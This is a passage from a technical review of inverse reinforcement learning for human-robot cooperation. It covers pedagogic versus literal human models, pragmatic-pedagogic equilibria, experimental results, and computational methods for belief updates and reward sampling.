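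Brooks and Szafir ran an experiment of this general kind online with 102 people, who moved a character across a grid to a given goal without colliding with a virtual robot. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased them. Before the real trials, the researchers told participants which behaviour to expect, gave them a practice trial and tested their understanding. Participants' movements carried information about the behaviour they expected, although Brooks and Szafir caution that inferring it from actions alone may be noisy. This is evidence against leaving the robot out of the likelihood, at least when it is in the way. The experiment doesn't address whether people expect a helpful robot to give the best reply, because this robot wasn't helping.

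If the rationality coefficient β is known, it takes about 36 choices on average to distinguish a chopping rate of 27 per cent from one of 12 per cent, to odds of 20 to 1. If β is unknown, tomato-toast trials alone can't show whether a person who chops 12 per cent of the time has β = 1 and takes the robot's ignorance into account, or has β = 2 and expects the best reply. The experimenter also needs soup trials, where the first person chops 88 per cent of the time and the second 98 per cent.

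## Interpreting a human who acts to inform the robot

A cook who knows that the robot is still guessing the dish may give up some immediate reward to inform it, like the person in the paperclip-and-staple game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that game, the sacrifice increases the total reward for a range of preferences. If the person and robot both make only staples, the total reward is 92(1 − θ). If both make a mixture, it is 51 whatever θ is. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry paperclips and the mixture are equal at about 0.55. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each for every θ between those values, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

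A person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot is *pedagogic*. A *literal* robot interprets actions as if the person were working alone, while a *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person is pedagogic. Even a literal robot benefits from a pedagogic person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which such a robot ran maximum entropy IRL on one demonstrated path and then had to act alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited the other good area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations.

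### How people show a task

People do behave differently when they have a learner in mind. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model the difference in two steps. An observer first computes P(R | path), the literal belief in reward function R after seeing a path. A demonstrator who is showing the task then picks paths according to that belief:

P_show(path | R) ∝ P(R | path)^α

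The exponent α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths. In the soup-or-salad example at β = 1, the pot and the onion have equal value to someone making soup, who picks each 47 per cent of the time when working alone. But choosing the pot raises a literal observer's belief in soup to 0.84, while choosing the onion raises it only to 0.66. With α = 1, a demonstrator picks the pot 53 per cent of the time and the onion 42 per cent. With α = 5, the demonstrator picks the pot 77 per cent of the time and the onion 23 per cent.

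Ho and colleagues tested this online with two groups of 60 people. In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching it, and the other half for how well a partner did after watching them. Participants could reach the upper-right goal by going up first or right first, but going right first initially looked like a trip to the lower-right goal. Those paid for their partner's performance took the clearer, up-first route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They also swerved more often on the way to the lower-right goal, which the model had not predicted.

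In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were showing visited a wider mix of safe colours than people who were not, and they revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). A standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching recovered the rewards better from the showing group's paths.

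The two groups earned about the same number of points in the second experiment, because a detour over safe tiles did not reduce their score. So the experiment is good evidence that people teach when teaching does not lower their reward, but it provides little evidence of how much reward they would give up to teach.

### When the likelihood depends on the belief

The demonstrator in that formula cares only about being understood. A person cooking with a robot also wants a good meal, and will stop teaching once the robot knows enough. Fisac and colleagues therefore include no separate reward for teaching. They make the action value depend on the robot's belief b, so informing the robot is valuable only as far as it improves the meal.

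The person sees the robot's action a_R and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The robot updates its belief using that likelihood:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

At the next step it takes π_R(s′, b′), the action with the highest expected value under its new belief. The value of the person's present action includes what follows from that:

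Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[ Q(s′, b′, a_H′, π_R(s′, b′); θ) ]

These equations are circular. The value of chopping tomatoes depends on what the robot will believe after seeing the human chop them. That belief depends on how likely people with each goal are to chop, which depends on the value of chopping. A solution is a *fixed point*, a set of values and beliefs that reproduce each other. Fisac and colleagues call it a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

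They solve for it backwards in time. At the last step no later belief matters, so Q is just the reward. At the step before, the solver has the value of every later state and belief, and has to find one set of likelihoods that is consistent with the beliefs those likelihoods produce. It does this for every state, belief and robot action, then moves one step earlier. The solver has to find the rule for updating the belief as it goes, whereas in an ordinary planning problem with hidden information that rule is known in advance.

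The tomato dinner is small enough to solve by hand. The robot purées after a chop if its belief in soup is above one quarter. If we assume that it will purée after a chop, then from even odds and at β = 1, a chop raises its belief in soup to 0.88, as before. This is above one quarter, so the assumption holds.

The opposite assumption, that the robot toasts after a chop, contradicts itself. People would then chop 27 per cent of the time for either dish, so a chop would leave the belief at 0.50, and at that belief the robot purées. There is therefore only one equilibrium from even odds.

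The person also has to know the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treat any errors as part of the noise in people's choices. This is reasonable over two or three turns with one robot, but less so for someone who joins halfway through.

### More than one equilibrium

At β = 1, there are two equilibria for any starting belief in soup between about 0.04 and 0.25, because either expectation about the robot turns out to be correct. For example, at a starting belief of 0.05, if people expect the robot always to toast, a chop gives it no information and it toasts. If they expect it to purée after a chop, a chop raises its belief in soup to 0.28, just above the 0.25 threshold, and it purées.

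The equilibrium in which a chop means the person wants soup has a higher average reward whichever dish the person wants. The average is 2.76 when they want soup and 1.76 when they want toast, compared with 0.73 and 1.73 in the other equilibrium. But neither player can move to it alone. A person who chops for a robot that ignores chops gets toast, and a robot that purées when people chop without meaning anything by it will usually ruin the meal.

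Fisac and colleagues give a purer example, with a blue button, a red button and an object of each colour. Pressing blue can stand for either object, provided both players expect the same pairing. People tend to match the colours, an obvious choice that game theorists call a *focal point*. The equations don't favour either pairing, so a solver may return the one people don't expect. Fisac and colleagues leave this problem open.

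### Results in ChefWorld

Fisac and colleagues tested the equilibrium in ChefWorld, their simulated kitchen in which only the robot can purée or toast. In a version with two recipes, salad needs chopped spinach and soup does not. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm it, so it switches to soup and completes the meal. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to complete it.

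This literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, not that the person is cooking alone. The best-response likelihood rests on the same assumption. A person who believed the robot knew the recipe could leave the spinach to it, so waiting would be weak evidence against salad.

With four recipes and a robot that starts with no preference among them, the proportion of correct meals was:

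| Simulated person | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A correct meal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so at β = 1 a person is at most 2.7 times as likely to take an action that guarantees the meal as one that ruins it. The robot can infer little from such noisy choices, however it interprets them. At β = 5, the ratio can reach 148. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium does about as well as standard IRL with a person who never makes a mistake.

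The simulated person in these results follows the same equilibrium that the robot has computed, with a β the robot knows. Both players also differ between the columns of each row, since in the IRL column the person doesn't teach and the robot doesn't expect teaching. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation.

Malik and colleagues, who found a much faster way to solve the game, separated the two in their own cooking task. The equilibrium there includes a striking piece of teaching. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, even though bread would be useful, because bread could also mean soup. With four recipes, they paired each kind of simulated person with each kind of robot and counted correct meals:

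| Person | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaches, no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| teaches, some errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| acts as if alone, no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| acts as if alone, some errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Most of the gain comes from the person's teaching, which raises success with every robot, by up to 60 points. When the person teaches, a literal robot that expects no errors does as well as a pragmatic one. The pragmatic robots have a clear advantage only over the literal robot that expects errors, and only when the person teaches. When the person acts alone and makes errors, the literal robot that expects errors does best of the four, although gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

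Agents can also learn to teach and to interpret demonstrations pragmatically without anyone solving for a fixed point. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, to arrange three blocks in any of 35 ways. For example, suppose the green and red blocks start side by side and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving blue would leave it near both blocks and make the goal ambiguous, so a good teacher moves green to blue instead. Each arm earned an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. The pair learned faster than arms without the extra rewards, especially from few demonstrations. Both arms were controlled by programs that learned by the same rule, so this is evidence that the arrangement works once both sides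 adopt it, but not that people will adopt it.

### The literal robot's ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a stronger reason to want a pragmatic robot. A literal robot can misunderstand a person who never makes a mistake, no matter how rational it assumes the person is.

Suppose k actions are equally good for the person's true goal, m actions are equally good for the only other goal, and all k are among the m. A perfectly rational person working alone picks each of the best actions equally often, so the probability of a given shared action is 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. If the robot's belief in the true goal was b, seeing that action raises it to

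b′ = m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This ceiling is always below 1, and if k equals m, the belief doesn't change. In the block game, k is 1 for the both-on-the-side target and m is 2 for the other, so the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b). A starting belief of 0.2 can't rise above 0.33.

Assuming a higher β doesn't help. Someone with the one-in-each-place target is indifferent between the two actions, so they play "side" half the time at every β, and someone with the other target can play it at most twice as often. In some other games, a moderate β does better than the limit given by the formula because small differences in value affect how often people choose each action, but the robot still can't be certain.

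Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot that starts below one third incorrigible in the short term, because no action by the person can correct it. The short-term qualification matters because the block game ends after the person and the robot each act once. In a longer task, a literal robot could learn from the person's later actions.

### One round of reasoning about each other

Solving for a full equilibrium is too slow for most robots to do while they work. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace it with a short chain of imagined players:

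- **H0** is a person who acts as if alone.
- **R1** is a literal robot. It interprets actions as coming from H0, then chooses its reply by a Boltzmann rule with its own coefficient, β_R.
- **H2** is a person who expects to work with R1 and values each action by its average result over R1's replies.
- **R3** is a robot that interprets actions as coming from H2 and gives the best reply. This is the robot that actually runs.

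Take the block game with a starting belief of 0.2 in the both-on-the-side target, and set β_R = 1. After "side", R1's belief is 0.33, so it expects 0.67 from replying "side" and 1.33 from replying "top", and it replies "side" 34 per cent of the time. After "top", it is sure of the other target and replies "side" 88 per cent of the time. Averaging over these replies gives the values for H2:

| Target | Value of "side" | Value of "top" |
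|---|---|---|
| both on the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| one in each place | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants one block in each place is no longer indifferent between "top" and "side" but prefers "top", because it leaves R1 less room for error. "Side" therefore signals that the person wants both blocks on the side. After seeing "side", R3 assigns that target a probability of 0.31 if the person's β is 1, 0.53 if it is 3, 0.71 if it is 5 and 0.95 if it is 10. This probability approaches 1 as β grows, while the literal robot's stays at or below 0.33.

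The argument works only if R1 sometimes makes mistakes. If R1 always gave its best reply, it would answer "side" with "top" and "top" with "side", and build one in each place whatever the person did. Both actions would then be worth 0 for the both-on-the-side target and 2 for the other target, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either, and R3 would learn nothing. If the robot sometimes errs, the person has a reason to choose the action that makes the right reply more likely.

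How often R1 errs matters a great deal for real people. At β_R = 10, R1 answers "side" with "side" only about once in 800 times, and the two actions differ by 0.0025 for the one-in-each-place target. The person's β would then have to be about 545 for seeing "side" to raise R3's belief to one half. The authors derive the general pattern: for starting beliefs below one third, the person's β has to grow exponentially with β_R. Their theorem takes perfect rationality as its limit, where any difference is enough, but no real builder compares options that finely. They also describe the result as a focal point, where the lone worker's habits determine what each action should mean. The chain thus provides a way to choose among conventions, which the equilibrium equations lack, and this may turn out to be its most practical use.

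One round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if two conditions hold:

- Every goal has its own signal. The actions that are best for H2 under one goal must not be best under any other.
- Signalling is free. Each of those actions must still allow the highest reward that the team could get if the robot knew the goal.

In the proof, the first condition ensures that R3 becomes certain of the true goal after one action as the person's β grows. The second ensures that R3's best reply then earns as much as a fully informed team could, which is the most any pair of strategies can earn. A program can check both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

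The conditions are hard to meet. Giving each goal its own signal requires at least as many human actions as goals, which rules out rewards with continuous weights unless the actions are continuous too. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward by making one of each. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work cases where one action is best for several goals and the robot needs more than one step to tell those goals apart.

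### When the person isn't teaching

All of this assumes that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about that. In their example, a robot doesn't know whether people may walk on the grass. If grass is fine, someone who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees a person on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 0.67. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, puts it at 1. The literal robot's conclusion is right but too weak if the person was teaching, and the pragmatic robot has ruled out the truth if the person was just walking and grass is fine.

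They generalise this to any game in which person and robot share a payoff U(person, robot):

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(alone, literal) ≥ U(alone, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because a teaching person by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a person acting alone would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person acting alone. So a literal robot with a teaching person never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a person acting alone.

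The proof is correct, but it doesn't settle which robot to build. It compares two mismatches that involve different people, and part of the difference between them is due to teaching being helpful. A designer can choose the robot but not the person, so the choice depends on how much a pragmatic robot gains with people who teach, how much it loses with people who don't, and how many of each there are.

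The block game gives a concrete case. Suppose two people in ten want both blocks on the side, the robot knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational:

| Correct shapes out of 10 | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot (R3) | 10 | 6 |
| Literal robot | 8 | 8 |

The numbers follow the ranking, and the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach. That threshold rises to 78 per cent if only one person in ten wants both blocks on the side, and falls to 14 per cent if three in ten do. A literal robot is safer when one goal is much more common than the others, because it usually sticks with that goal and is usually right.

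### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot started with equal belief in the eight reward functions, watched a path and picked the most probable reward function. The pragmatic robot assumed that a teaching person earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus of κ times the increase in a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. Its parameters had been chosen in earlier work to match these demonstrations.

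As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But when both robots learned from people who were showing the task, the pragmatic robot still did slightly worse, although that difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was in the model of how people teach.

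Part of the explanation is that people who set out to teach don't always do so. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who switch between the two models from one action to the next. An even mixture fitted the group best and gave the pragmatic robot 97 per cent accuracy, but individuals varied widely, and simulating that variation lowered its accuracy to 90 per cent.

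Milli and Dragan acknowledge that a fall of ten points is too small to explain the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead. People must depart from the model in other ways that the researchers didn't identify. The pragmatic robot did no better when it used the better-fitting mixture as its model of the person.

A model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two goals, three actions and nine observations. One model gives the observed actions four times the likelihood that the other does, but a robot using it assigns the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 using the other. (The paper's formula for the second figure has one factor too many; the data give 0.148, and the claim still holds.) The weaker predictor assigns too little probability to an action that only one goal can produce.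 This greatly lowers the likelihood it gives the observed actions but doesn't affect the inference, since the action identifies the goal anyway. A designer who picks a human model by how well it predicts movements may therefore pick the wrong one.

The experiment was limited to one task, with eight possible rewards and no penalty for detours. The robot also only watched, whereas a person who can see the robot misunderstand has more reason to teach and more chances to correct it.

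### The reply

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that even if the model of the person is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. In the block game with a starting belief of 0.2, the literal robot builds one in each place whatever the person does, so the two people in ten who want the other shape cannot get it. With the pragmatic robot, everyone has an action that gets them the shape they want.

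But a robot that responds more readily to signals also responds to actions that nobody meant as signals. Half of the people who want one block in each place and aren't teaching will play "side", and the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape for them. Among all people who aren't teaching, it gets four shapes in ten wrong, while the literal robot gets two in ten wrong. So the reply gives priority to whether a person who knows how the robot works can always correct it, but doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, who measure how often the robot is right. Being able to correct the robot matters more when a wrong guess does more harm and the person has time to learn how the robot behaves, and less when a stranger uses the robot once. The reply rests on theory and a computed example, with no data from people.

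The closest thing to a direct test is a small pilot by Malik and colleagues, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. Participants were told that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. Over all the tasks, the student robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly more successful than the observer with five possible recipes, and about as successful with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student. The pilot can't show how a pragmatic robot would do with people who haven't been told to teach it, because every participant knew which robot was which.

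Many participants nevertheless said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to "eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she was working with. If that is common, telling people that the robot is still learning may help more than changing how it interprets their actions, since a literal robot benefits from their teaching too. Milli and Dragan reach a similar view by a different argument, and suggest working on robots that are easier for people to teach.

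## Computing action values and the belief over rewards

Whichever likelihood a designer picks, the robot has to turn it into numbers. When the candidate rewards and the actions are few enough to list, the calculation with the best-response likelihood goes like this:

1. List the candidate values of θ and give each a prior probability b(θ).
2. List everything the person could do in the present state, including waiting.
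3. For each θ, solve the task as if both players knew θ, and store the joint action values Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
4. For each θ, keep the value of the best robot reply to each human action, multiply it by β and exponentiate. Divide each result by the sum over the listed human actions.
5. When the person acts, multiply each b(θ) by the probability of that action under θ, then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1.
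6. Take the robot action with the highest average value, Σ_θ b′(θ) Q(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

In the tomato dinner, seeing the human chop raises the robot's belief that the human wants soup from 0.50 to 0.77. Puréeing then has an average value of 3 × 0.77, or about 2.3, and toasting has an average value of 0.23, so the robot purées.

Step 3 takes most of the computation, and the robot can do it before anyone enters the kitchen. After that, an update with 100 candidate rewards and 20 actions for each player needs 40,000 table look-ups, which take a small fraction of a second. Subtracting the largest βQ from every βQ before exponentiating prevents overflow, which otherwise occurs in double-precision arithmetic once βQ passes about 709.

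Step 6 gives an action no credit for the information it would bring. Planning over beliefs fixes this but costs far more.

### What the person expects of their own later choices

Someone who reaches for the wrong jar now may well do so again in a minute. Every way of computing Q requires an assumption about these later mistakes.

Suppose a person who wants soup can go to the stove, where the only remaining action is worth 2, or to the cupboard, which holds the right jar, worth 2, and two wrong ones, worth 0. With these invented numbers, no discounting and β = 1, three kinds of action value give different predictions for the first move:

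| Action value | Value of the cupboard | Probability of going there |
|---|---|---|
| optimal Q | 2 | 0.50 |
| Q with later errors averaged in | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| soft Q | 2.24 | 0.56 |

*Optimal Q* treats the person's current action as noisy and all later actions as optimal. Ramachandran and Amir use it, as do Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It suits someone who rarely makes mistakes or doesn't foresee them.

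Averaging in the later errors describes a person who knows that they may grab the wrong jar, and who therefore leans towards the stove.

*Soft Q* comes from the soft Bellman equation. The person still chooses noisily later, but gets a bonus for having options, so two useless jars make the cupboard more attractive. Pitis describes choosing between the optimal and soft equations as a design decision about whether an agent values its own ability to choose, but for a robot interpreting a person, whether that person values having the choice is a factual question.

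According to Pitis, the soft value at each step exceeds the best action's value by at most (1/β) log of the number of actions. With ten actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bonus can total as much as 23 units over a long task, while the meal itself may be worth 3. An equal bonus on every route cancels out, but a robot using soft Q will expect people to favour places with many things to do. At β = 3, the three probabilities in the table are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50, so the choice of method matters mainly for people whose choices are noisy.

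Scoring whole paths by exp(β × total reward) also gives 0.56 in this example, because nothing in it is random. When outcomes are random, the path model can give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose a stock cube is always worth 1, while home-made stock is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half. Both are worth 1 on average, so the person is indifferent under all three kinds of action value. If the path model weights each path by its probability times its exponentiated reward, home-made stock gets 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻¹ = 10.23 against 2.72 for the cube, and a probability of 0.79. This happens because the lucky outcome is treated as something the person chose. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this by averaging over random outcomes before exponentiating.

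The same procedure works with other models of human error. Bajgar and colleagues mention one in which the person is rational except for occasional lapses, and others in which the person is systematically irrational. Each changes the likelihood in step 4 but not the use of Bayes' rule.

### The list of options

Step 2 matters because the probability of what the person did depends on everything they could have done instead. In the soup-or-salad example, picking up the onion raises the belief in soup to 0.66. If the pot was out of reach and the robot knew it, the belief should be 0.77, because a person making soup would have only one good action left, which is picking up the onion.

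For some behaviour, the list of options isn't obvious. When someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be switching it off and doing nothing. They then translate each option into robot behaviour that the reward function can score, a step they call *grounding*. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to follow, and switching it off stands for the same path up to that moment, then standing still. The robot can then treat being switched off as a comparison between these two paths.

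Listing the same option several times also distorts the result. Suppose the counter holds five identical lettuces and the robot lists each one separately. At β = 1 and from even odds:

| Person picks up | Belief in soup, one lettuce | Five lettuces listed separately | Five lettuces listed as one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| onion | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| a lettuce | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

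If the person is making salad, the model now assigns most of the probability to the extra lettuces and much less to the onion. The robot therefore learns too much when the person picks up the onion and too little when they pick up a lettuce, though nothing about the person has changed. In a starker example from Pitis, 11 candidate replies have equal value and ten are paraphrases of one another, so the Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent.

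Soft Q-values carry the error back to earlier steps. At β = 1, listing five lettuces instead of one raises the value of being at the counter by 1.3 for a salad-maker but only 0.2 for a soup-maker, so the robot will also misread the human's walk to the counter.

The simplest remedy is to group options that have the same consequences, give each group one entry and, if necessary, split its probability equally among its members. This restores the original beliefs, as the last column shows. Grouping assumes that the person's noise arises when they decide what to pick up. If it arises when they reach for the item, having five lettuces does make grabbing one by accident more likely, and the ungrouped list is more accurate.

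When options are similar without being identical, Pitis points to the *nested logit* model. It gives each group k its own coefficient β_k and the group value

V_k = (1/β_k) log Σ_{a in k} exp(β_k Q(a))

The person chooses a group with probability proportional to exp(μV_k), and then chooses among the actions in that group. The coefficient μ sets how strongly people favour better groups. If μ equals every β_k, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. With μ = 1 and β_k = 10 for the lettuces, seeing the person choose the onion gives a belief in soup of 0.68, which is close to the grouped result, but the designer still has to decide which actions to group together.

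Bobu and colleagues avoid hard boundaries in *LESS is More* (2020), which concerns choices among trajectories, the paths of a moving arm or body. They divide each trajectory's weight by the amount of company it has:

P(ξ; θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ; θ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

The similarity s is 1 for trajectories with identical features and falls towards 0 as the features diverge. Five identical options each get a fifth of their former weight, which has the same effect as grouping them. Two options with a similarity of 0.5 together count as 1.33 options.

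The correction depends on the features capturing what the person cares about. If the person cares whether a lettuce is wilted and the features leave that out, the model treats fresh and wilted lettuces as the same option and can't account for the person's choice between them.

A designer can test for the problem without committing to a remedy. Pitis suggests fixing two actions and checking whether the odds between them change when other actions are added or removed. In the kitchen, that means adding lettuces and checking whether the ratio of pot choices to onion choices changes.

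### Continuous actions

A hand can move in any direction, so the sum in step 4 becomes an integral:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(ξ; θ)) dξ

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, sort the usual ways of handling it into three groups: ignoring Z, estimating it from random samples, and replacing it with its largest term. Their example is small enough to solve exactly. A robot learns at what angle s to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants the cup horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. Suppose the person holds it exactly horizontal, and the robot starts from even odds with β = 1:

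| Treatment of Z | Belief in "horizontal" |
|---|---|
| exact integral | 0.95 |
| largest term | 0.83 |
| ignored | 0.03 |

A robot that ignores Z becomes almost certain of the wrong answer after a perfect demonstration. The horizontal reward is at most −5, while the vertical reward is never below −1.57. Without Z, the robot cannot tell that −5 was the most the person could get.

Ignoring Z is harmless only if Z is the same for every θ. Hoegerman and Losey say that, when rewards are weighted sums of features and the weight vectors have length 1, this requires the possible feature totals to form a sphere centred on zero. A solid ball would also work, as long as the trajectories spread evenly in all directions. Feature totals in real tasks are seldom spread this way. For example, the features are near zero for a path that stays low and level, but large for one that swings high and tilts.

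Random sampling replaces the integral with the average of exp(βR) over N trajectories. This average omits a constant factor, the volume of the trajectory space, which is the same for every θ and cancels. Sampling works well at low β, but at β = 5 most of the integral for the horizontal reward comes from a strip of angles about 0.04 radians wide. Ten random samples all miss this strip about three times in four.

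In Hoegerman and Losey's cup example, using only the largest term is more accurate than sampling at high β and less accurate at low β. They prove that the resulting error in the belief vanishes as β grows, but their proof replaces the integral with a finite sum in which one trajectory dominates. In the integral itself, the width of the peak also matters. The horizontal reward falls off five times as steeply as the vertical one, so at high β the largest term leaves the odds between them wrong by a factor of five. This error rarely has a noticeable effect on the belief after one clear demonstration, because the odds are already enormous. It can matter when the demonstration is ambiguous, and over three demonstrations the factor becomes 125.

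Jeon and colleagues list other approximations that use more of the shape around the peak: a quadratic approximation around the demonstration, a Laplace approximation (which fits a bell curve at the peak) and *importance sampling*, which draws more samples where the reward is high and corrects for the oversampling.

Every method requires deciding what counts as an evenly spread set of alternatives. Sampling evenly over an arm's joint angles gives a different Z from sampling evenly over hand positions, because it samples some hand positions more densely than others. This is the continuous version of the lettuce problem, and similarity weights help here too, since they reduce the influence of the regions where the sampler happened to put most of its trajectories.

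### Sampling from a large set of rewards

Listing candidates also stops working when θ is a set of weights. Ten values for each of five weights make 100,000 planning problems. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) draws a few hundred or thousand rewards in proportion to their posterior probability instead. In its simplest form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, it starts from some θ and proposes a nearby θ′. It moves there with probability

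min{1, P(θ′ | data) / P(θ | data)}

and otherwise stays put. Rewards that explain the data well turn up often among the visited values. The overall probability of the data cancels in the ratio, so nobody has to compute it.

Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, has to find the optimal Q for each proposed reward before it can evaluate the likelihood. That means solving a planning problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times. Bajgar and colleagues turn the calculation round. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a table of Q-values and reads off the reward that would produce it:

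R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Rewards can be computed from Q in one sweep through the states, while computing Q from rewards takes repeated sweeps. This calculation is also smooth if a soft maximum replaces the hard one, so the sampler can use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that are still usually accepted.

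On small grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds needed per effective sample, that is, per sample after discounting for how much successive samples resemble each other:

| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

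PolicyWalk and ValueWalk gave matching posteriors on the nine-state grid, so the extra speed didn't reduce accuracy there. On three standard control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train. Once trained, it chose an action in under a millisecond.

Sampling Q-values avoids planning only if the table of values has as many free numbers as the reward does, as Bajgar and colleagues point out. This limit matters for household robots. If the reward is five weights on speed, mess and so on, almost no table of Q-values corresponds to an allowed reward, and the sampler has to solve planning problems again.

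In practice the sampling runs can be short. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards 100 warm-up steps, collects 200 samples and keeps about 50 of them so that neighbouring samples are less alike. It restarts the run whenever a new demonstration arrives. A robot helping in a kitchen probably can't wait for a new run each time. It could sample beforehand, treat the 50 rewards as its list of candidates and use the six-step update during the meal, until one or two candidates have nearly all the probability and it needs a new set of samples. Variational methods, which fit a distribution of a fixed shape instead of sampling, are faster. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports one that closely matches ValueWalk's samples on small grids.

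None of this removes Z(θ) when the person's actions are continuous. The acceptance ratio contains Z(θ)/Z(θ′), which doesn't cancel. Hoegerman and Losey borrow a solution from statistics, *Double Metropolis–Hastings*. For each proposed θ′, an inner sampler invents a demonstration ξ′ that a person with reward θ′ might have given. With one real demonstration ξ, the acceptance ratio becomes

[P(θ′) · exp(βR(ξ; θ′)) · exp(βR(ξ′; θ))] / [P(θ) · exp(βR(ξ; θ)) · exp(βR(ξ′; θ′))]

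Both normalisers now appear in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The new reward is favoured only to the extent that it explains the real demonstration better than a simulated one. The inner sampler is approximate when it stops after a limited number of steps. In the cup example, the method took 20 per cent longer than the sampling and largest-term methods.

Hoegerman and Losey compared all four treatments on simulated people who each gave three demonstrations of pushing a box, closing a door or pouring coffee. Double Metropolis–Hastings recovered the weights most accurately in every task, and ignoring Z recovered them least accurately. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so this comparison tests only the arithmetic. In a further study, ten people physically corrected a robot arm towards a path that the researchers had shown them. Double Metropolis–Hastings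 again had the lowest error. Accuracy also improved when the robot treated each correction as building on the one before, apparently because people were often fixing mistakes from their previous push. A better normaliser can't solve this problem, which comes from the usual step of multiplying separate likelihoods.

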